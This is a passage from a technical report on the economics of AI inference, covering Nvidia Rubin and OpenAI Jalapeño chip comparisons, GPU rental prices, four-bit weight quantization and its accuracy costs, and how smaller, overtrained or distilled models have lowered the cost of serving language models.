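| 150 | Nearly 8× | Between 1.5× and 3× | At least 2.6× |
| 200 | 5× | 3× | About 1.7× |

At ordinary speeds, Rubin's remaining advantage almost exactly matches the gain expected from its specifications. It has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell and costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 chip, so it provides 1.44 times the bandwidth per dollar.

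Ibarra and colleagues partly defend the old baseline, since Rubin's software is also at an early stage and should improve. But Rubin's software starts further along because it can use Blackwell's kernels, whereas Blackwell had to start without Hopper's. Rubin therefore already benefits from some of the work that made Blackwell faster, and its later software gains may be smaller. SemiAnalysis had also not verified CoreWeave's measurements, which came from a pre-production rack.

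Rubin's largest cost advantage over Blackwell chips with July 2026 software comes at 300 tokens a second, the fastest the GB300 can run, where Rubin is 5 times cheaper. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports the company's claim that Rubin lowers cost by up to 35 times compared with the GB300. None of the DeepSeek-R1 results comes near that figure, but Nvidia's claim is about agents, whose long histories should suit Rubin's larger and faster memory.

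### Jalapeño and other chips built for inference

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, only for running models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Blackwell racks on InferenceX, measuring throughput per kilowatt of the chips' rated power. On gpt-oss-120b, Jalapeño's best throughput was 85,448 tokens a second per kilowatt, 1.9 times the GB200's 44,960. OpenAI rates its chip at 700 watts and the GB200 is rated at 1,200, so Jalapeño's throughput per chip is only about 11% higher.

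OpenAI also reports a ratio of 53.7 on the same model, at 535 tokens a second per user, the fastest the GB200 could go. At that speed, the GB200's throughput had fallen to 427 tokens a second per kilowatt, a hundredth of its best, while Jalapeño's had fallen to about a quarter of its best. This is an advantage for a service that sells very fast answers, but it has little to do with the cost of ordinary ones.

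For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt is 1.7 times the GB300's at best throughput and 104 times at 169 tokens a second, the GB300's fastest speed without speculative decoding. Neither side used speculative decoding in that comparison. SemiAnalysis' cost of $0.14 at 167 tokens a second implies that a GB300 rack produces about 3,300 tokens a second per kilowatt, surely with speculative decoding, since the same rack also reaches speeds of 240. Jalapeño produced 12,258 without it. Jalapeño's advantage at this speed is just under fourfold when the GB300 uses speculative decoding, as a host would, though it should grow once Jalapeño uses it too.

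OpenAI published no costs, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) estimate in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that the chip produces almost as many tokens per dollar as Rubin, which they consider a fairer comparison because both use the latest type of memory. Some of Jalapeño's savings come from the chip company Broadcom charging OpenAI a lower margin than Nvidia does, which is not technical progress. Shan and colleagues watched some runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests did not include long agent sessions.

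Jalapeño has so far contributed little, if anything, to cheaper inference. OpenAI planned to begin installing it by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the initial production to come in late 2027.

Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell chips that keep more of their data in fast memory beside the arithmetic units, or that plan the data's movement in advance. They are built for speed, and InferenceX had no cost results for them as of August 2026. Software can copy some of their methods on ordinary GPUs. TileRT, for example, replaces the thousands of separate kernels in decode with a single one that runs continuously. On the model GLM-5, it reached 340 tokens a second on eight B200s, while the fastest previous result was 181, on a GB300 rack. But it serves only one user at a time, so each chip produces fewer tokens in total than a chip in a slower, conventional set-up.

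### Why the long-run gain is slower

A tenfold gain from one generation of racks seems hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year, which would be a factor of 2.2 over two years. Epoch AI's measure rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations a second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, a factor of 2.5.

Epoch AI's measure excludes gains from shorter number formats, larger memory, faster networks and better kernels, and its average includes older chips that companies were still buying. InferenceX includes all of those improvements and compares the newest system with one from the previous generation, on a model poorly suited to the older system. The factor of 1.6 in bandwidth per dollar from the H100 to the B200 is much closer to Epoch AI's trend than to SemiAnalysis' ratios.

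For dividing the credit between engineering and model design, the slower measure is the better estimate of the chip's own contribution. Much of the remaining gain needed new hardware and new software together. A large network of chips saves nothing until engineers write software to spread a model's experts across it, and it would save little on a small dense model.

### Chip rents in 2025 and 2026

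InferenceX's cost figures are based on a fixed hourly price for each chip, but rental prices have changed. H100 rents fell during 2025 and then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. Most observers had expected rents to fall as Blackwell chips came into service. Instead, demand from coding agents and users of open-weight models absorbed the available chips, while higher memory prices made new servers more expensive and delayed some purchases.

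Prices continued to rise. Between August and October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's cloud division raised its hourly price for reserved H100 capacity from $5.19 to $5.97, and the cloud company Runpod raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99.

A 38% rise offsets about ten months of chip improvement at Epoch AI's average rate. A company that kept renting Hopper chips to run DeepSeek-R1 that winter, with software that was no longer getting faster, would have paid more per token.

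Rental prices can also change which chip costs less per token. SemiAnalysis found that, at 104 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b, the B200 produced 41% more tokens than AMD's MI355X and cost less per token. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) reports the opposite for the same model, with the MI355X producing 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar. A cloud company that specialises in AMD chips hosted Signal65's MI355X tests, which used AMD's own serving software and gave that chip a 30% lead in performance. Price made a larger difference, as Signal65 used average rents of $7.80 an hour for the B200 and $4.71 for the MI355X. At those rents, the MI355X would produce about 17% more tokens per dollar even with SemiAnalysis' throughput figures.

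Judging by the same rents, customers do not seem to value Blackwell at ten times Hopper, since a B200 at $7.80 costs only about twice as much as an H100 at $3.99. Scarcity explains part of this, because companies that cannot get Blackwell chips will pay more for old ones, and SemiAnalysis notes that H100s are still good value for training. But a host that pays twice as much for ten times as many tokens can keep or pass on a large saving that is unavailable to hosts that have to stay on Hopper.

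Hosts' profits depend just as much on whether they own their chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that the cloud company Crusoe, which charged $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-R1, could produce them on H200s for at most $2.96, a gross margin of 45%. This estimate uses the cost of owning the chips and leaves out idle time. In March 2026, renting an H100 cost twice as much as owning one, by SemiAnalysis' estimate of the ownership cost. If the same was true of the H200, a host that rented its chips would have paid up to $5.91 to produce the million tokens that Crusoe sold for $5.40.

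## Quantization: gpt-oss and the move to four-bit weights

Part of Blackwell's advantage over Hopper in the InferenceX tests came from four-bit arithmetic. Four-bit weights also save money on chips that cannot do four-bit arithmetic, because the server has fewer bytes to store and read. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with nearly all its weights stored in about four bits each instead of the usual 16. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, have since released much larger models in similar formats.

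### Sixteen, eight and four bits

Models usually store their weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, several bits give an exponent that sets the scale, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the digits. BF16, the most common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, so neighbouring values lie less than 1% apart. The usual eight-bit format has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, with neighbouring values roughly 7% to 12% apart. FP4 has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

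Most weights are much smaller than 0.5, so a program divides them by a scale before rounding and stores the scale to undo the division later. A single scale for a whole layer would be too coarse, and one for each weight would cancel the saving, so block formats share a scale among neighbouring weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main block formats. MXFP4, an industry standard, gives each block of 32 values an eight-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16, and its eight-bit scales can also fall between powers of two. Including the scales, MXFP4 takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits.

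Take four weights from one block: 0.03, −0.11, 0.16 and 0.46. The largest has to fit under FP4's maximum of 6, so the ideal scale is 0.46 ÷ 6 = 0.077. NVFP4 can store 0.078, which is close. MXFP4 has to choose between 0.0625, which is too small, and 0.125. (The example leaves out a second scale that NVFP4 applies to the whole layer.)

| Original weight | NVFP4: stored value | NVFP4: restored weight | MXFP4: stored value | MXFP4: restored weight |
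|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −1.5 | −0.117 | −1 | −0.125 |
| 0.16 | 2 | 0.156 | 1.5 | 0.188 |
| 0.46 | 6 | 0.469 | 4 | 0.5 |

If the same block also contained a weight of 3.0, both formats would need a scale of 0.5. Both 0.03 and −0.11 would then become zero, and 0.16 would become 0.25. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) identifies such outliers as the main obstacle to four-bit formats. Outliers are more severe in activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from the text and multiplies by its weights. Smaller blocks help because each outlier reduces the precision of fewer other values.

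### What shorter numbers save

Gschwind lists three gains from quantization: the model takes up less memory, the chip reads fewer bytes for each token, and many chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. The worked example shows how the first two combine. Its set-up is unchanged here except that it uses grouped attention, in which eight heads share each set of keys and values. This shrinks the cache of an 8,192-token request from 21.5 GB to 2.7 GB.

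| Weights | KV cache | Cost per million tokens, one request | Requests in a full batch | Cost per million tokens, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 bits | $23.66 | 186 | $0.57 |
| 8 bits | 8 bits | $11.83 | 424 | $0.25 |
| 4.25 bits | 16 bits | $6.61 | 224 | $0.47 |
| 4.25 bits | 8 bits | $6.39 | 449 | $0.24 |

Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the cost for one request and cuts the cost per token for a full batch by a factor of 2.28. A full server reads nearly all of its 640 GB of memory in each step, which takes about 24 milliseconds in any format, so the cost per token depends only on how many requests share the step. Halving the size of each cache doubles that number. Halving the weights frees 70 GB, which increases the space for caches by 14%, from 500 to 570 GB. Together, these changes let 2 × 1.14 = 2.28 times as many requests share each step.

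Quantizing only the weights saves far more when a server handles one request than when it runs a full batch. With 4.25-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, the cost falls by a factor of 3.6 for one request but by only 17% for a full batch, where the caches take up most of the memory. Once weights and cache are both at eight bits, reducing the weights further saves about a cent per million tokens. A vendor that measures the speed of a single conversation will therefore report a much larger gain than the cost reduction at a busy service.

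The table doesn't show the third gain, faster arithmetic, because reading memory is the bottleneck in every row. Faster arithmetic matters for prefill, and it usually requires low-precision activations as well as low-precision weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that current chips multiply four-bit weights by eight-bit activations no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) therefore reduces a later DeepSeek model's activations to four bits too, so that the model can use the faster four-bit circuits in Nvidia's Rubin chips.

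Measured gains are smaller than the bit counts suggest. Using four-bit weights and activations on a B200, Egiazarian and colleagues ran a single layer up to 3.6 times as fast as in 16 bits, close to the maximum possible speedup of 4 times. The full Llama 3.3 70B model ran only up to 2.2 times as fast, because attention and other steps still used numbers with more bits. Kiely of Baseten told Latent Space that each halving of the bits makes a model about 30% to 40% faster, so the two halvings from 16 to 4 bits make it 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

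### gpt-oss-120b

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 114.7 billion of the larger model's 116.8 billion parameters belong to its experts. OpenAI quantized the expert weights to MXFP4. If the other 2.1 billion parameters take up 16 bits each, the model should need about 65 GB, 61 for the experts and 4 for the rest, which matches the published file size of 60.8 GiB. With all its parameters at 16 bits, it would need 234 GB.

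Four-bit weights let the model run on one 80 GB H100 instead of three. They leave about 15 GB for caches, and a request of 8,192 tokens needs about 0.3 GB, so the chip has room for about 47 such requests at once. At 16 bits, the weights would nearly fill three H100s and leave room for about 20 requests in total.

Four-bit weights save less on a larger server. Spread over eight H100s, the 16-bit model would leave room for about 1,320 requests and the four-bit model for about 1,870. Since a full server takes the same time per step with either model, the cost per token would fall by a factor of only 1.4. SemiAnalysis measured a cost of 1.5 cents per million tokens on a B200, and how much that figure depends on the four-bit format therefore varies with the size of the installation.

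For a single user, the four-bit format roughly halves the data read per token. The model uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, and the chip would read about 10 GB if they were all stored in 16 bits. With the experts quantized, it reads 5 GB. The parameters outside the experts, about 1.5 billion, are not quantized and account for 3.1 GB of that.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on H100s, which lack four-bit arithmetic. These chips have to expand the weights before multiplying, so four-bit weights save memory and bandwidth but don't speed up the arithmetic. On a Blackwell chip, they can do all three if the serving software also lowers the precision of the activations.

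### Rounding a finished model

Post-training quantization starts from a finished model. An engineer runs sample text through it to see how large the activations get, chooses scales and rounds the numbers. The better methods do more than round to the nearest value. GPTQ, for example, rounds a layer's weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. Other methods use rotations, multiplying the weights by one matrix and the activations by its inverse, which keeps the layer's output the same but spreads each outlier's size over its neighbours. Egiazarian and colleagues found that rotations help MXFP4 but, with simple rounding, hurt NVFP4, whose small blocks already limit the damage from outliers.

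Hosts routinely quantize models, which takes little computing compared with training. Kiely says Baseten converts most new open models to NVFP4 for its Blackwell chips and then checks that they are no less capable. His colleague Taha described an experiment with the model GLM-5.2 in which Baseten quantized more layers than Nvidia had in its own version. Throughput rose by 20%, and the output probabilities stayed closer to those of the original model. The team had chosen layers whose rounding errors partly cancel each other out.

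### Training a model for low precision

Quantization-aware training keeps a precise copy of every weight but calculates the model's answers with rounded ones, so the model learns with the rounding in place. The training program must also calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, which is difficult because a small change usually leaves the rounded value the same. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to ignore the rounding when calculating this effect and apply the correction to the precise copy. Enough small corrections eventually change the rounded value. The finished model needs only the rounded weights.

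OpenAI did this during post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that reasons and follows instructions. Kimi used the same approach for K2 Thinking, with four-bit integers for the expert weights, and reports that this makes the model generate text about twice as fast. The company says it chose this approach because reasoning models write such long answers that ordinary quantization often makes the models much worse. Kimi later switched to MXFP4 weights and eight-bit activations for K3 "for broad hardware compatibility".

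DeepSeek trained the experts of DeepSeek-V4 the same way. Its program rounds each weight to four bits, then converts it to eight bits for the calculation without further loss, so DeepSeek could reuse its existing eight-bit training software. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its practice answers with the same four-bit weights that users will get. This makes the practice realistic and cheaper, since writing these answers accounts for most of the cost of reinforcement learning, according to *InfiX-V1*.

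Applying quantization-aware training to a finished model can make the model worse. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia compared it with simple rounding and with distillation from the original model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | 16 bits | Rounded to NVFP4 | Further training | Distillation |
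|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, GPQA Diamond | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

AceReason had learned much of its mathematics through reinforcement learning. Further training on the worked solutions from an earlier stage overwrote some of what it had learned, while distillation preserved it. Distillation needed only about 0.3 billion tokens for the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron, so a well-equipped host could do it without the developer's help.

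No controlled comparison shows how much better it is to build quantization into the original post-training, as OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek did, than to add it later. Moonshot reports all of K2 Thinking's scores for the four-bit model, and OpenAI's model card has no results for a 16-bit version of gpt-oss.

### Losses in accuracy

Egiazarian and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B kept more than 99% of its average score on four common tests of knowledge, arithmetic and language when its weights and activations had eight bits. With four bits for both, it kept about 95% to 96% in NVFP4, with either simple rounding or the best methods. In MXFP4 it kept 88% with simple rounding and 93% with their own method. Large models kept up to 98% or 99% in either format. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) later reduced the average gap between the two formats from 10% to less than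 1% by choosing scales more carefully. But *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) found that adding NVFP4's extra scale for the whole layer generally made MXFP4 less accurate when weights and activations both had four bits.

Tests with short inputs miss some of the harm quantization does to performance. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on writing longer texts. Eight-bit versions lost less than one percentage point on average. Three methods that stored only the weights in four bits lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The losses grew with the length of the input and were often larger in languages other than English. They also varied enormously between models, so a host cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another. On a test of finding facts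 in long texts in many languages, the worst method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points, while Qwen 2.5 72B's score rose slightly.

For reasoning models, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends eight-bit weights and activations, or four-bit weights with 16-bit activations, as lossless settings. It found larger losses on harder problems and in models trained with reinforcement learning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that rounding directly to NVFP4 noticeably reduced quality, even with some layers left in eight bits, so Laguna's developers also had to use distillation.

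Aggressive quantization can also make answers longer, which eats into the saving. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Format | Problems solved | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
| 4 bits for weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
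| 3-bit weights (AWQ method) | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

If three-bit weights cut the cost per token by a factor of 5.3, in proportion to the bits, the cost per answer would fall by a factor of only 1.2, and the cost per correct answer would rise by a factor of about 1.5. With four bits throughout, a fourfold saving per token would shrink to about twofold per correct answer.

In about half of the three-bit model's failures, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Rounding affects the model most when it is already unsure what to write next, and at those points rounding made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more likely. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the probability of 50 such words, which shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. Larger models were less affected by rounding. One with 14 billion parameters lost only 4 points on average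 at three bits, and four-bit weights alone did little harm even to the smallest model.

### Engineering or model design

Quantization arguably counts as engineering because the model keeps its architecture and number of parameters, as Gschwind points out, and because a host can quantize a model it did not build. Going from 16 to 8 bits fits this description well, since almost any model still works well afterward without retraining.

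Four-bit weights are harder to classify as hardware-aware engineering or model design. Jokar finds that the large mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026 with four-bit weights don't use rotations. They use block scales, keep sensitive parts in formats with more bits and, where developers report it, use quantization-aware training. Only the developer can include that last step in the original training. The full saving also depends on the chip, as with gpt-oss-120b.

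A workable rule is to credit engineering with whatever a host can save by rounding a finished model at acceptable quality, and model design with any further saving that requires training. By this rule, engineering gets most of the credit for the step to eight bits. The split for the step to four bits varies by model, and design gets more of the credit for small models, long inputs and difficult reasoning.

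A comparison that tracks one model's cost over time can leave out the saving from four-bit weights entirely. Because gpt-oss-120b was released with four-bit expert weights, none of the later fall in its cost comes from the switch to four bits.

### How far the bits can fall

A 16-bit number can be halved in length only four times before it reaches a single bit, and the last halvings reduce accuracy the most. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model. Shortening its expert weights from 16 to 3 bits reduced its memory from 97 to 19 GB and its average score from 72.7 to 70.9. Going from 3 bits to 2 saved only another 6 GB and cut the score to 58.7. Giving more bits to the more sensitive experts, while keeping the average at 2, raised the score to 62.6.

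Larger models may tolerate two bits better. *GSQ* (2026) reduced the weights of most experts in Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, from four bits to two. The model did about as well in mathematics and programming, but worse on GPQA Diamond and on the longest inputs. The scales also take up a larger share of the space as the weights shrink. With MXFP4's blocks, halving the four bits per weight would reduce the total only from 4.25 bits to 2.25.

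The time spent on arithmetic also limits the gains from quantization. With weights and cache at exactly four bits, the eight H100s in the example could hold about 900 requests, at a cost of about $0.12 per million tokens. If the chips still calculated in 16 bits, the multiplications would take 18 of the 24 milliseconds in each step. At two bits, the chips could hold about 1,850 requests, but the multiplications would take 37 milliseconds, longer than reading the memory. A host would then have to quantize the activations too, which is harder than quantizing weights.

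Even a perfect fourfold saving from the move to four bits would equal only about six and a half months of decline at the 13-fold yearly rate Roodman measured. The twofold gain that Kiely and Moonshot report equals about three months.

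## Small models that replaced large ones

Using smaller models has saved developers even more than quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 3 billion parameters can now do some of the work that once required one with 175 billion.

### How a small model catches up

A model's ability depends on its training text as well as its size. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens a year later. Training on more and better text improves a model of a given size, so a smaller model can do as much as a larger one trained on less or worse text.

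In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between size and data. They used the formula

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and experiments supply the other constants. The best division is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in their own model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. But this rule minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who expect many requests deliberately go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. This is called overtraining.

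The table compares three models with the same loss to show how far overtraining can go. It uses constants that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated in 2024 from the same experiments.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1× |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3× |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2× |

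Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of the same text would be enough. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and inference about two, so the 35-billion model saves as much computation as its extra training used after 2.5 trillion tokens of use, and the 17.5-billion model does so after 24 trillion. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) tested the idea with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that quality kept improving. It also found that the usual method of estimating the constants overstates the benefit of extra data in such long runs, so the last row is probably optimistic.

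Distillation gets more out of each training token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". In ordinary training, the model learns only that the next word was "Canberra". In distillation, a larger teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%, and the student learns to reproduce the whole list of probabilities by minimising

distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

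over all possible next tokens. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when this helps. A student with a limited number of training tokens learns more from a teacher than from the text alone. With enough data, ordinary training does at least as well. A better teacher can even produce a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it closely.

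Developers can do all of this without changing a model's architecture, meaning how its layers and attention heads are arranged, so it counts as model design only in the broad sense.

### GPT-3 and Llama 3.2 3B

The best-known comparison of a large model with a small successor comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For each month, Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model that scored at least 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. He took old prices from the Internet Archive, averaged input and output prices, and considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

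In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that qualified, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the host Together.ai offered Llama 3.2 3B for $0.06, a thousandth of the price. The price of a model scoring 83% had fallen 62-fold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 12-fold a year. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, so the causes of the price drop can be separated only for the older comparison.

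GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and its successor has about 3 billion, 58 times fewer. If cost is proportional to parameter count, the smaller size accounts for 59% of the 1,000-fold fall on a log scale, leaving a factor of 17 to explain. Chips improving 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year would account for a factor of 2 to 3 of that, and serving software, quantization and lower margins would have to account for the remaining factor of 5 to 8.

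The assumption about cost is reasonable for prefill, where arithmetic limits speed, but in decode the KV cache matters too. With 16-bit numbers and GPT-3's maximum context of 2,048 tokens, the worked example's eight H100s can hold 30 GPT-3 requests or about 2,700 Llama requests. A full server takes the same time per step with either model, so each Llama token costs one-ninetieth as much. A factor of 3 in that difference comes from architecture, because each group of three attention heads in Llama shares its keys and values. The remaining factor of 30 comes from size and accounts for 49% of the thousandfold fall.

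The calculation also assumes that OpenAI priced GPT-3 near cost. OpenAI was the only company selling a model at this level in 2021, and it cut GPT-3's price to $20 in September 2022. If that cut came entirely out of profit, the underlying cost fell only 333-fold over the three years, and the 58-fold reduction in size explains 70% of the fall. If better serving made the cut possible, the reduction in size still explains 59%.

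Much of the reduction in size was possible because GPT-3 had little training data for its size. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. With the constants used above, the formula predicts that a model with 11 billion parameters would match GPT-3's loss if trained on 9 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.2. More data would then account for a factor of 15 of the 58-fold reduction, and better data, distillation and later training would account for the remaining factor of almost 4. This split is rough because the formula predicts loss on one collection of text rather than MMLU scores.

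### Small models in 2026

Appenzeller mentioned a 1-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-3, and models at GPT-3's level have hardly shrunk since he wrote. Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 models in early 2026. The smallest has 0.8 billion parameters and, according to Qwen, scores 48.5% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, when it answers directly.

Progress has been faster at higher levels. The table compares Qwen's own results for two other models in the family with those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All three reason at length before answering.

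| Test | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 88.8% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions, more options) | 79.1% | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.2% | 81.7% | 80.1% |

The 4-billion model has 29 times fewer parameters than gpt-oss-120b, but its tokens are not close to 29 times cheaper. For a single user, the chip reads only about 5 GB per token to run gpt-oss-120b, because it is a mixture-of-experts model with four-bit weights. The chip reads 8 GB per token to run the 4-billion model, which Alibaba published in 16 bits. The smaller model still needs far less memory, so it fits on cheaper hardware and leaves more room for caches. Parameter count was a fair guide to cost when both models were dense, as in Appenzeller's comparison, but it is a poor one for mixture-of-experts models.

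### Intelligence per Watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how much of the progress in small models came from the models and how much from chips. They tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters on about a million questions. Half were real chat requests and nearly all the rest reasoning problems. They divided each model's accuracy by the average power the chip drew, and compared the best model and local chip of each year:

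| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Questions answered successfully | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a 5.3-fold rise in accuracy per watt to a 3.1-fold gain from models and a 1.7-fold gain from hardware. On a log scale, models contributed about two thirds of the rise. Accuracy per joule, which unlike accuracy per watt accounts for how long an answer takes, rose 18-fold, with 3.1-fold from models and 5.9-fold from hardware. This lowers the models' share to 39%.

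The model factor is the same in both cases because it is the ratio of the two success rates, 71.3 ÷ 23.2. It measures the improvement in answers, not energy use, so the hardware factor seems to include any energy the newer model saves. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters and Mixtral about 13 billion, so some of the hardware factor of 5.9 probably comes from model design.

The study cannot separate the effects of training from those of architecture either. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), a summary from the Stanford laboratory behind the study, attributes the 3.1 figure to architecture, training and distillation together. Because the researchers processed one request at a time, the results apply better to a laptop than to a busy server.

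### The densing law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimated how fast the model size needed for a given ability is shrinking. They trained a series of reference models and calculated how large a reference model would have to be to match another model's test scores. A model's "capability density" is that size divided by the model's actual size. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model that matches a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

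The first Llama models had densities below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density available doubled every 3.3 months. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, which covers 51 open models instead of 29, the doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

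A doubling every 3.5 months is an almost 11-fold increase a year. If cost fell in proportion to size, that would account for nearly all of the 13-fold yearly fall in prices that Roodman measured, leaving a factor of only 1.2 for chips, quantization and serving software combined. Chips alone have improved faster than that. The periods and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that the law overstates how much cheaper small models have made inference.

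Benjamin and Lawrence call the law "very suspect" in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They object that the reference models are tiny and that the study does not control for obvious confounding factors. They also ask why it counts parameters rather than computation, since developers may have spent more and more computation on training small models. The largest reference model trained for the loss formula has 0.8 billion parameters, so the calculation extrapolates a long way to reach models with tens of billions. Some of the study's researchers work for ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM models, and trained the reference models on MiniCPM's data.

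Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data, which fits the calculation for GPT-3. They found that distillation and pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network, usually lower density. Meta used both methods to make Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B, and the smaller model is less dense. It could still be better than a model of the same size trained without distillation, so this result does not show that distillation is useless.

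### Do the small models really match?

Appenzeller acknowledges that test questions can leak into training data, as do Xiao and colleagues. A small amount of leakage would not overturn Appenzeller's comparison. Meta reported an MMLU score of about 63% for the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, and leaks would have to account for some 20 of those points to bring the model below GPT-3's level.

Developers can also train on exercises that resemble a test without using its questions, which is legitimate but makes newer models hard to compare with older ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) corrected for this by giving old and new models the same relevant practice before testing them. They found that old and new models with the same amount of training computation then did equally well on MMLU. The benefit of overtraining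 holds up under this correction, since an overtrained model has used more training computation than an ordinary model of its size. The benefit of better data is less certain, because part of the factor of almost 4 that more data leaves unexplained in Appenzeller's comparison could come from practice for the test.

Small models fall furthest behind on facts. A model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem, but it has to store facts such as the year a university opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models released over several years on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. In mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge depended more on total parameters than on active ones.

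Benjamin and Lawrence found faults in 131 of the questions and showed that Li's estimates of the size of closed models are unreliable. Li agreed, and said that an AI agent had produced the study in about four days. But Benjamin and Lawrence still found no improvement over time in any check they ran. They point out that this result does not refute the densing law, which concerns other abilities.

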